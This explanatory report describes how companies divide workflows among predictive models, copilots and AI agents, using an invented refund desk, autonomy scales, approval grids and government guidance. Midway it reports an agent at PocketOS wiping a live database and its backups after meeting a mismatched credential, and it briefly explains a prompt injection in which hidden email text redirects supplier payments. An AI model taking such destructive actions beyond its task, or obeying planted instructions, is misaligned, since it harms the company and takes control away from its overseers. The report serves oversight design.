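# Dividing work among predictive models, copilots and AI agents in companies: roles, limits, approvals and rollback

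## What predictive models, copilots and agents do in a company

Companies give artificial intelligence three roles in their daily work. A predictive model informs a decision by outputting a score, a class or a forecast, but changes nothing itself. A copilot advises a person, usually by drafting a reply or recommending a step, and the person decides and acts. An agent carries out tasks itself, choosing and calling software tools to change records, send messages or move money. A company that uses all three has to decide which role to use at each step of a workflow and how much an agent may do before a person reviews its work.

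Predictive models, copilots and agents differ in what happens to their output. A predictive model's score has no effect until someone reads it, and a copilot's draft waits until a person accepts, edits or rejects it. An agent's action takes effect directly. One way to classify a system is to consider what would happen if everyone in the department went home at noon. Scores and drafts would pile up unused, but an agent would keep sending payments to customers' accounts. A bad score or draft does harm only if a person uses it, as people often do, whereas a bad action may do harm before anyone notices, and somebody then has to undo it.

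### An invented refund desk

This example of dividing the work uses an invented retailer and invented figures. The retailer's refund desk receives 10,000 requests a month.

| Size of request (invented) | Requests a month | Mean amount | Total requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 8,000 | $40 | $320,000 |
| $100 to $500 | 1,800 | $220 | $396,000 |
| Above $500 | 200 | $900 | $180,000 |
| All | 10,000 | $89.60 | $896,000 |

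Four in five requests are small, and they take most of the labour but account for only 36% of the money. The 200 largest make up 2% of the requests and 20% of the money.

Suppose a customer service desk has a fraud model, a drafting copilot and a refund agent, and a customer asks for $40 back for a lamp that arrived broken. The fraud model gives the request a low score, say 0.03, and the clerk who sees it will probably not look further into the customer's history. The copilot uses the message, the order and the returns policy to draft a reply granting the refund. The clerk sends, changes or discards the draft, and enters the refund in the payment system herself. The refund agent works from the same material, but it issues the refund through the payment system, closes the case and writes to the customer. The customer may receive the same message either way, but when the agent handles the request,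 no employee enters the refund.

### A role is not a technology

An AI system's role depends on what the surrounding software does with the model's output, not on the kind of model. A single large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, could serve as a predictive model, a copilot or an agent, producing text in each role. It outputs a fraud score if the prompt calls for a number between 0 and 1, and a draft if the prompt calls for a reply. To make it an agent, engineers add a list of tools with a description of each. The model can then output a request to call one of them, such as the refund function with an order number and an amount. The surrounding program runs the call and feeds the result back to the model, which outputs its next step.

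*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent by this loop. An agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person, whereas an ordinary program follows a fixed script.

Older technology can change roles too. A fraud score informs the clerk who reads it, but if someone adds a rule that refuses every request above 0.9, the score and the rule together act on customers. This seems to be common. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. In it, 59% said their virtual agents either act within rules without routine review or finish processes without approval. The figure was 56% for predictive analytics and 54% for generative tools. If the technology determined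 the role, the figure for predictive analytics should be close to zero. Some respondents may have attributed a rule's actions to the model, but the effect on the customer is the same.

A system's internal design alone does not determine what it does in a company. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) show that one common design, in which a coordinating program hands out work to several others, can execute a plan, collect specialist advice or merely log and monitor what other programs do.

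Product names are an even less reliable guide to a system's role. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) think the "copilot" metaphor suits software that stays in the background until a person summons it. But a vendor may add an execute button to such a product without changing its name. The same software can also have different roles in different departments. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, the chief product and technology officer of Basware observes that one agent might advise an employee in one workflow and act unsupervised in another. Basware sells invoicing software, so he has a commercial interest, but his observation doesn't need supporting data, because companies decide an agent's role workflow by workflow, whether or not they do so deliberately.

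### Four functions and five user roles

Engineers were dividing tasks between people and machines long before language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked on the remote control of undersea vehicles, drew up a ten-level scale of automation. It runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything without involving the person. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) kept the levels but split the task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a system has four levels of automation instead of one.

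The profiles fit the invented refund desk well. The fraud score automates most of the acquiring and analysing and leaves the rest to the clerk. The copilot automates part of the selecting, since it proposes one answer for the clerk to start from. The agent covers all four functions.

The middle of the ten-step scale is also useful because it marks where advice turns into execution. In ascending order, the computer suggests one option, carries it out if the person approves, carries it out unless the person objects within a set time, or carries it out and then reports. The border between a copilot and an agent lies between the first two of these steps. The only difference on the clerk's screen may be one button, but the drafting copilot has no connection to the payment system, while an agent that waits for approval does and can pay people if the approval check fails. One step further up the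 scale, silence counts as approval, so a payment goes through if the clerk is at lunch when the period for objections runs out.

The 2000 model has limits as a guide to agents. It treats a task as one pass through four functions, while an agent may repeat them dozens of times in one case, gathering more information after each action. It also doesn't account for the size of a decision, so a $40 refund and a $900 refund get the same profile. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do rather than simply removing work, but it is unclear how well their functions and levels predict that change. In a reply to the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations. The four functions are therefore a good way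 to describe which parts of a task are automated, but a less reliable way to predict how carefully a clerk will read the drafts.

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without the user's involvement, and they name five levels of autonomy after the user's remaining role. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same across levels and change only the user's role. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The right-hand column below applies these roles to the invented desk.

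| User's role | In the research example | At the refund desk (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summaries and code | A clerk works the case and calls up a draft when she wants one |
| Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, splits the tasks with it, can take over its work at any time | A clerk and the agent share out the parts of a case |
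| Consultant | Comments on the plan and steers; can pause the agent but not take control | The agent works the case and asks the clerk how generous to be |
| Approver | Supplies logins and confirms the report's format; the agent does the rest | The agent pays, except where a rule requires a supervisor's consent |
| Observer | Reads the activity log and has an emergency off-switch | The agent pays every claim it accepts; a supervisor can only watch or shut it down |

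The levels describe what a given employee will be doing all day, which the four functions leave vague. They also treat autonomy as separate from skill. A very capable agent can be at the lowest level if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a narrow, simple job. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the levels, traces them to the Sheridan and Verplank scale, and requires stricter governance as the level rises.

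The levels have two gaps for a company. First, they don't account for the amount of money involved, so an agent that may refund $50 before it needs an approver is at the same level as one that may refund $5,000. Second, Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services. At a refund desk that may well be the customer, who should not be the approver. A company that adopts the levels therefore has to put a named employee in the user's place.

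A company also has to check whose role a label describes. The consultant is the person in Feng and colleagues' scheme, but in an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it is the AI, which takes a substantive part only when a person invokes it. "Operator" is more confusing, because two managers could agree that a process is "at operator level" and mean opposite things. Feng and colleagues use it for the lowest level of autonomy, with the person in charge throughout, while the Basware executive's ladder of advisor, collaborator and operator uses it for an agent that works independently within tested limits.

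### Ability, access and authority

All these schemes touch on the distinction between ability, access and authority, but companies need it in a plainer form. Ability is what a system can do competently if it has the means. Access is the tools, data and passwords it can reach. Authority is what the company permits it to do on the company's behalf.

An example from Anthropic shows the difference between ability, access and authority. An employee comes back from a trip and asks an agent to file the receipts. The model has the ability to read the vendor and amount from a photographed receipt, but it can't file anything until the company gives it access to the expense software. Its instructions may also include a rule against submitting expenses before the user confirms. Without that confirmation, the agent lacks the authority to file the claim and must stop and ask, even if everything in the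 claim is correct.

Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish agency, which grows with the tools an agent can use, from autonomy. An agent with only a calculator that runs all day unsupervised has little agency but much autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps consulting its user has much agency but little autonomy. Authority covers both, along with the question of amount.

People usually confuse the three by treating ability and access as permission. After a successful demonstration (ability), an engineer connects the payment system so that the pilot can begin (access), and everyone then acts as if someone had decided what the agent may pay out. In the Basware executive's experience, many companies never make that decision and leave the default settings in place.

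Companies usually define what their staff may do. A new shop clerk may refund up to a set amount on her own but must call a supervisor for more. She may send the refund only to the card that paid for the goods. She can see a customer's address but may not change it on the strength of a phone call. These rules limit the damage from one mistake or dishonest act, even though she might judge a $900 claim as well as her supervisor does. Business systems such as SAP already apply many of these rules by defining what a person in a given job can do, and a Basware executive wants the same for agents. An invoice agent, for example, may need to read a supplier's record without needing permission to change the supplier's bank details.

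Bounded authority, which is permission to act alone within stated limits, applies this practice to an agent. Any action beyond those limits is refused or passed to a person. Anthropic's products do this on a small scale by letting the user set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". An agent may then, for example, read a calendar freely but have to ask before it sends an invitation.

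Agents are comparable to staff only up to a point. A clerk who notices the ninth broken lamp from the same street in one morning will probably mention it, regardless of her limit, and she can handle only so many cases in a day. An agent may not mention the pattern, and may not be held to a similar number of cases by its working speed. A company that gives an agent a clerk's limits therefore has to write down rules for much of what it used to leave to her common sense and working speed.

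### How far companies have moved from advice to action

Most businesses still do not use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports, from a nationally representative survey, that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used it from December 2025 to May 2026. The much higher figures reported elsewhere come from surveys of executives, mostly at large organisations.

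*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in 97 nations, conducted from 4 May to 8 June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said that their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Scaling was more common for chatbots, which mostly advise, at 47% of all respondents. McKinsey counts as an agent any system built on a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) that acts in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow by itself, a definition that doesn't specify whether those steps change anything important.

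A newer survey, published by EY (2026) in December, addresses the question more directly. In July and August, EY surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in 25 countries, nearly all of them top executives. Their organisations already used agents and had at least $250 million in revenue or budget. Of these, 83% used agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as searching company knowledge and summarising documents. Most of that work is advice, even if the software is called an agent. Sixty percent used agents for customer-facing tasks, and 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 21% let them initiate financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. The answers are self-reported and unweighted, and EY, like McKinsey, sells advice on the subject.

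Other figures are hard to reconcile with these. In November 2026 PYMNTS, a publisher of payments news and research, reported that 89% of large American companies used agentic AI, but that 78% would limit agents to reading company directories and 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. By contrast, more than half of Vanson Bourne's respondents described AI that acts without routine review or approval. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. PYMNTS reported what companies would permit, while EY reported what they already do, and "acts within rules without routine review" could describe filtering spam as well as making a payment. None of these surveys observed agents at work, as Anthropic's research on agent use has begun to do.

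The EY figure on financial transactions is the most useful of these figures because it refers to a specific action and leaves little room for interpretation. About four in five large organisations with agents, by that figure, do not yet let them start a payment. The invented retailer is in the remaining fifth because its agent issues refunds.

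## Dividing a workflow among the three roles

The invented retailer lets an agent issue refunds, but paying the customer is only one step in handling a request. The other steps are finding the order, checking the returns policy, estimating the chance of fraud, deciding the amount and writing to the customer. Mistakes at some steps do more harm and are harder to correct than mistakes at others. The company therefore does better to assign a role to each step, because a single role for the whole process will be too loose for some steps and too strict for others.

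### Listing the steps

Dividing a workflow starts with listing every step from the arrival of a request to the closing of the case, with one action per line. Whoever writes the list should sit with the clerks for a day or two, because written procedures tend to leave out what clerks find obvious. A clerk who "processes the refund" may look up the customer's earlier claims, deduct the postage and choose which card to refund.

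The next step is to mark every line where someone decides or changes something. A decision is a choice that could turn out wrong, such as whether a hairline crack makes a lamp "broken on arrival". A change alters a record, an inbox or a bank account. Choosing the amount of a refund is a decision and paying it is a change, even if the clerk does both with one click. Looking up an order is neither, and a mistake in the lookup does no harm until a later step relies on it.

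Each line then gets a role, though some lines don't need AI. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that software with a fixed sequence of steps may suit some uses better than an agent. For example, a program can check whether a customer is within a 30-day return window by subtracting one date from another, and using a language model for this could only add errors.

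Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, divided one of its workflows in this way. Its staff have to write a memo on the source of each client's wealth. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, the bank's agents extract information from tax filings and property documents, draft the memo and check it. They run only when a predefined workflow triggers them. People review the work after the agents have processed the financial documents, and a designated reviewer approves the final memo. The system's role is to advise, because its output is a draft, even though the bank calls it agentic.

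### Testing each step

A company can save time by first checking whether a law or contract reserves a decision for a person, because if so, a person must make it. For instance, some data-protection laws restrict fully automated decisions about people, and a client's contract may name who has to sign. For the remaining steps, the company has to weigh how much harm an error could do, how fully people can reverse it, how easily they can check the result, and the volume and speed of the work.

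The harm from an error includes its effects on other people. If the desk wrongly grants a $40 refund, the retailer loses $40. If it wrongly refuses one, the customer loses $40 and the retailer may lose the customer. Nobody at the desk may find out about the mistake, because many people won't dispute a refusal over a small purchase. IMDA also considers how many business processes depend on the agent and whether it can reach personal data or outside systems, since either kind of access makes a failure worse.

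How easily an action can be reversed depends partly on how much time has passed. MGI Research's *How Should Enterprises Think About Finance AI Safety and Governance?* proposes that when an agent acts while a person watches, the person must be able to override it before the action becomes irreversible. Suppose the retailer can cancel a refund until six in the evening, when its payments go to the bank. A supervisor who reviews the day's refunds at five can stop a bad one, but by the next morning can only ask for the money back. An action also becomes harder to reverse once it creates obligations to somebody else, as a contract or a sale does.

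A result is easy to check if the reviewer has something to compare it with. A reviewer can compare a refund with the price on the order in a few seconds. Without a photograph or a call to the courier, however, the reviewer can only guess whether a lamp arrived broken. MGI Research recommends limiting AI to an assisting role where no objective standard exists for grading the work. Adding an approver doesn't solve this problem, because the approver would have to redo the work or trust it.

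High volume is usually the best reason to use an agent. If a clerk needs five minutes for each request (another invented figure), the 8,000 small requests take about 667 hours a month, or the full working time of about four clerks. The 200 large ones take less than 17 hours. But because an agent works faster than people, it may repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices the first one.

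Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation software, applied similar tests to its own IT helpdesk. According to IMDA's case study, it scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, and an engineer signs off before anything runs. The agent doesn't touch the last 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports that it saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study is evidence that a company can sort its work this way, but it gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell whether Dayos put the boundaries in the right places.

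### The grid of consequence and reversibility

The choice of role for each step usually depends mostly on how serious an error would be and how likely it is to be reversible. A simple grid combines these two factors, with examples from the fictional refund desk.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Small consequence | Agent alone, with spot checks: labelling a case "damaged in transit" | Agent alone within tight limits: a $40 refund |
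| Large consequence | Agent with approval, or with a person ready to step in quickly: suspending a customer's account | A person decides, or at least approves first: a $900 refund |

A wrong label does little harm, and anyone who notices it can correct it. If a company can't give an agent authority over steps like labeling, it probably shouldn't give the agent authority over any step.

The $40 refund is harder to undo than the labels. The retailer can try to charge the card again, but the customer may dispute the charge or have closed the account, and recovering the money may cost more than the refund itself. The agent can pay it alone only because the amount is small, so a limit on the amount is essential here, whereas a limit hardly matters for the labels.

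An account suspension can be undone with one click, but until then an honest customer can't place an order or see her invoices. An agent may suspend accounts if a person learns of each suspension immediately and has time to look into it. If the alerts go to a mailbox that someone reads only on Mondays, a person should decide whether to suspend an account. Refunds of $900 are large and hard to recover, and few enough for a person to decide each one.

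The grid can mislead, most obviously because a reversed action may still have done harm. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible and expects no lasting damage from errors in that tier. But suppose the agent resets a password for an impostor, who copies the payroll files ten minutes later. A second reset locks him out, but he still has the files. The agent asks the user to confirm its proposal before it acts, but here the user is the impostor. Dayos may well verify identity by other means, but the case study doesn't describe any. For a step like this, the company should rate the harm that can happen before the reversal.

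Small actions also add up. If the refund agent wrongly grants 3% of the small requests, the company loses $9,600 a month on 240 refunds, more than it would lose on ten wrong $900 refunds. An agent that misapplies one line of the returns policy may repeat the error in every case, whereas a clerk's mistakes are usually scattered. Customers who notice the error may also tell others. The company therefore has to place each step on the grid twice, once for a single action and once for a month of them.

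The consequence of a step also depends on what uses its output. IMDA gives the example of a made-up stock figure in a supply chain. Entering a number in an inventory table seems harmless and is easy to correct, but if later steps use that table to reorder goods, the company ends up with too much stock or too little.

Finally, the grid rates the action that the company had in mind, but an agent may take a different one, so a company should rate each step by the worst action that its permissions allow. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. While an agent was doing an ordinary job there, it came across a credential that didn't match, and it reacted by wiping the company's live database, backups included. PocketOS's chief executive claimed that the agent had blanket permission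 to run deletion commands without asking anyone. The planned task would have gone in the top left of the grid, but the agent's permissions belonged in the bottom right. The backups should have made the deletion reversible, but the agent could reach them too.

### Separation of duties

Bookkeepers have long had a rule, called separation of duties, that whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. It keeps one careless or dishonest employee from sending money out of the company alone. The rule applies to agents with little change. An agent that prepares a payment shouldn't approve it, and an invoice agent, as in the Basware executive's example, shouldn't be able to change a supplier's bank details.

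The bank details matter because of an old fraud in which someone writes to a company in a supplier's name and asks it to pay the next invoice into a new account. An agent makes this fraud easier if it reads the mail, edits the supplier's record and pays the invoices. A thief then needs only one convincing email, or one with hidden text that the model follows as an instruction (prompt injection). If the agent can read the record and prepare the payment but not edit the record, the email alone cannot redirect the payment. A person changes the details after calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

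Separation is possible only if the payment system can distinguish the parties, and it treats two agents that log in under the same account as one user. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own verifiable identity, that nobody be able to pass on an agent's authority, and that employees not give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. These measures still don't prevent an employee from telling her agent to prepare a payment and then approving it herself. The log would show two identities even though only one person was involved, so the approver should be somebody other than the employee for whom the agent is working.

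A US official and a vendor give similar advice in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, says he wouldn't want to give an agent his own privileges. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, which sells security products, recommends dividing a workflow among several agents and giving each only the privileges it needs for its part.

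It is less clear whether one agent can approve another's work. Two agents built on the same model will often misread a sentence in the same way, and a malicious message that fools the first may fool the second. A second clerk may notice what the first missed because they differ in experience and mood. An automated approver is more useful if it works from different information, for example by comparing the refund with the payment record without reading the customer's message.

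Giving the two agents different goals also helps, although IMDA lists this among the risks of using several agents. In its example, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Customers will be angry if the block comes after the offer, but if the second agent reviews refunds before the first offers them, it provides the kind of check that companies want a credit department to provide on sales.

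### How a chain can remove the human decision

A company may assign every role sensibly and still remove the human decision when it connects the systems. Suppose the example refund desk starts with a fraud score, a copilot and a clerk who decides every case. In March, the customer service team feeds the score into the copilot, which then drafts acceptances for customers with low scores and requests for more evidence for the others. In June, the IT department adds an agent that pays the amount in each accepted draft, so the clerk need not re-enter it. In December, as Christmas returns pile up, a manager turns on automatic acceptance for every draft with a fraud score below 0.1.

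From that day on, the fraud score determines who gets paid, although nobody chose this. The customer with the broken lamp and a score of 0.03 gets her $40, and anyone who has learned how to keep a score low also gets paid. The data team can still correctly say that its score only informs decisions, the customer service team that its copilot only writes drafts, and the IT department that its agent pays only accepted drafts.

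In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) expect that agents could shift how payments are started, away from explicit human instructions and towards decisions that agents mediate. They describe adoption as still early.

A company can use its list of steps to catch this problem. For each line marked as a change, someone traces the chain back to the last person who saw the case and could have said no. If there is no such person, the company has automated the decision, whatever the individual systems are called, and should run the tests on that decision as if it were a new step. Here the tests might well favour automation, since most of the requests are small. But the manager set no limit on the amount in December, so the agent would also have paid a $900 claim with a low score.

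Someone has to repeat the exercise whenever two systems are joined or a setting changes. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the May version of Singapore's framework added advice on managing changes, to keep small modifications from having larger effects as systems become more complex. Companies probably review new software more carefully than new settings, but in this example the setting caused the damage.

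### What governments recommend

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary. The ministry describes it as guidance that recommends measures, and the law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

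The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* reports that the minister, Josephine Teo, said it was "too early" to settle how to assign liability for an agent's mistakes, but that consumer protection law still covers the service. A retailer in Singapore therefore can't answer a customer's complaint by blaming the agent.

IMDA asks companies to consider three kinds of limit on an agent's powers. The agent should have only the tools and data its task needs. For routine processes, it should follow a set procedure instead of planning every step itself. And the company should be able to take the agent offline and contain the damage if it malfunctions. The May version adds a preference for limits that work the same way every time, so a company should block a tool outright before relying on instructions not to use it.

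The framework also lists factors for judging whether a task suits an agent. IMDA's January version had five factors that affect the impact of a failure, including reversibility, and three that affect its likelihood, such as the complexity of the task. The May version added two likelihood factors: whether an outside party supplies or runs the agent, and how complex the whole system is.

Human checkpoints, in both versions, can cover four kinds of situation:

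- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or creating a legal liability
- irreversible actions, for which IMDA's examples are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median
- cases that users define for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

The May version also recommends denying an action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable.

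IMDA probably intends the second item to allow some refunds and emails without approval. It says that checkpoints "can include" these actions, and its description of levels of autonomy gives a payment above a predefined amount as an example of something that needs approval. A strict reading would require approval for every refund and every email at the invented desk, which would leave the agent with little to do. IMDA doesn't give an amount or a method for choosing one, so a company has to set its own approval threshold.

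The cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand are more cautious. In their joint guidance of 1 May 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, they advise organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to keep reassessing them. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that agents should ideally handle only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and that organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency gains until standards mature.

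Both sets of guidance recommend narrow access and human oversight, but they would probably lead the retailer to different starting points. Under Singapore's framework, it could let the agent pay small refunds from the beginning if the limits were sound. Under the joint guidance, it would start the agent on labelling cases and finding orders, because even a $40 refund requires access to the payment system and customers' data. The difference makes sense because the joint guidance comes from security agencies, which worry about what an intruder could do with the agent's access, whatever the size of a typical refund.

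FedScoop's opinion piece *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* proposes a stricter scheme, with three levels of authority for American federal agencies. Advisory systems read and propose. Bounded agents take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment. Consequential agents may write to outsiders without review, alter important records or make decisions with financial effects, and would first need an independent evaluation. The refund agent would be on the top level, since it pays customers and writes to them. An independent evaluation seems a heavy requirement for a $40 refund, but the ladder, like the autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues, does not depend on the amount. The piece also recommends a written statement of each system's credentials, its reach and the actions it may take without approval, which would be useful in any company.

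Officials also disagree about how often a person has to be involved. At the 21 October event that MeriTalk covered, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop, while Rojas doubted that his department had enough staff to do that at every step. Singapore is still developing its position. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that in October IMDA introduced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms. In November, the government was still working with industry and other countries on safeguards and standards, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

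### Roles at the invented refund desk

The table applies the tests to the retailer's refund desk. The amounts are invented and provisional, since a proper approval threshold requires a separate calculation.

| Step | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request and find the order | Agent, with permission to read only | Changes nothing, and later steps will expose most mistakes |
| Check the return window and the price paid | Ordinary software | A fixed rule gives the right answer every time |
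| Estimate the risk of fraud | Predictive model | The score is a reason to look closer and proves nothing about one customer |
| Grant and pay up to $100 | Agent alone | Most of the volume; hard to recover, but cheap to get wrong |
| Grant and pay from $100 to $500 | Agent prepares, a clerk approves | Larger sums; the clerk can compare the claim with the order quickly |
| Grant and pay above $500 | A person, with the copilot's help | Few requests; facts often in dispute, and time enough to look into them |
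| Refuse a refund of any size | A person, with the copilot's help | The customer bears the error, and the company may never hear of it |
| Pay to a card or account other than the one that paid | A person | The usual route for theft, at any amount |
| Change a customer's stored details | A person, in a system that the refund agent can't edit | Separation of duties |
| Write to the customer | Agent after a payment of up to $500, otherwise the person who decided | Nobody can unsend a message, but a confirmation of a completed refund says little that could be wrong |

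If every request were simple, the agent would handle four in five alone, while people would still decide or approve most of the money. Refusals and unusual payments add to the clerks' share of the work, so the agent saves somewhat less labour than the four-in-five figure suggests.

Size determines the role in three of the ten rows, and the kind of action determines it in most of the others. Dayos sorted its tickets only by kind, which works for a helpdesk because one password reset is much like another. Sorting refunds only by size would be a mistake, because the agent would get both a $90 refund to the card that paid for the lamp and a $90 refund to an unknown account.

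The $100 boundary also gives customers a reason to keep each request below it. Someone with three broken lamps and a $240 claim could send three $80 requests, and the agent would pay them all without a clerk seeing any. The desk's software therefore has to add up everything the customer has claimed on the same order before it chooses a row.

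## Keeping scores and advice from becoming decisions

If a company traces each change back to the last person who could have rejected it, it will find the workflows in which nobody could. It may miss a workflow in which a clerk sees every case and could reject any of them, but almost never does. The output of the fraud model and the copilot then determines what happens to the customer, even though it is officially only advice to the clerk. This usually happens because the company has made disagreeing with a system more work than agreeing with it.

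### How a score or a draft comes to decide

A cut-off can turn a score into a rule. Suppose a desk receives 10,000 customer requests a month, 100 of them fraudulent, and the software labels every request with a score above 0.7 "high risk". The label catches 80 of the frauds, but it also appears on 2% of the 9,900 honest requests. That is 198 requests, or 71% of the 278 labelled. Now suppose a clerk can refuse a labelled request with one click, but needs a written justification and a supervisor's signature to grant it. She will probably refuse most of them, including those from honest customers, so the cut-off works as a refusal rule even though nobody wrote one. She also can't tell from the label whether a request scored 0.71 or 0.99.

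A copilot's default option can also turn advice into a decision. If a draft opens with "send" already selected, a clerk can send it with one keystroke, while rewriting it takes several minutes. Clerks may still read each draft if they have time, but a quota can leave them too little.

Suppose clerks used to handle 12 requests an hour, and a manager raises the target to 40 because they now have a copilot. Reading and sending a good draft takes one minute, and correcting a bad one takes six. A clerk who corrects four drafts and sends 36 unchanged has used the full hour, so she can correct at most 10% of the drafts and still meet the target. If 15% are wrong, six of the 40 need correcting, and at least two go out wrong however careful she is. Any quota limits how often a clerk can disagree with the copilot, and managers seldom calculate that limit.

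### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that use security scanners, borrows a distinction from research on people between errors of commission, which are following incorrect advice, and errors of omission, which are missing a problem that the system didn't flag. A clerk who refuses an honest customer because of a "high risk" label makes an error of commission. If she pays a fraudulent claim because it has no label, she makes an error of omission, which is harder to notice because there is no advice to question.

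Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if it had outperformed a human forecaster. The same clerk can show both tendencies, for example by sending the copilot's drafts unread but ignoring the fraud score because a wrong score once embarrassed her in front of a customer.

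It is uncertain how common automation bias is among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that didn't find it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find it among such experts found much weaker evidence. People who are paid by the task have little reason to check advice carefully. These findings are somewhat reassuring for companies with experienced staff, but less so for companies whose clerks have to meet a quota.

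The evidence on time pressure is also mixed, and the effect may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI. But a clerk whose quota leaves no time to correct a draft will send it whether or not she trusts it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of how people and AI perform together, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments, mostly on systems older than today's copilots. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than the person alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. One plausible reason is that people who are better than the AI at a task can usually tell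 when it is right, while people who are worse often can't.

The average doesn't reliably predict results at any single desk, but the pattern suggests a test to run before pairing clerks with a copilot. The company can give both the same hundred closed cases, separately, and see which makes fewer mistakes. If the copilot does, the company should closely review any changes clerks make to its advice. If the clerks are more accurate, they may stop using their own judgement once they start working with the copilot.

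Language models may make automation bias worse because, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes, their advice comes with fluent explanations that make it seem more credible. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for the others, although all of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. The trial was small, and a company would be unlikely to keep using a copilot that was wrong half the time, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to a refund desk. The trial does suggest that training alone won't solve the problem.

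*Trusting the Tool* reviews research in which explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a clerk can check whether a copilot's draft is right if the order, the delivery date and the customer's photograph appear next to it. A statement such as "the customer qualifies under section 4 of the policy" only gives her a reason to agree.

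### What happens when people overrule a score

The best field evidence, which comes from hiring, suggests that encouraging people to overrule advice is a poor remedy for accepting too much of it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and recruiters saw the colour but could hire whomever they preferred. The median worker left after 99 days, so the firms mainly wanted people who would stay. With the test, new workers stayed just over 25% longer.

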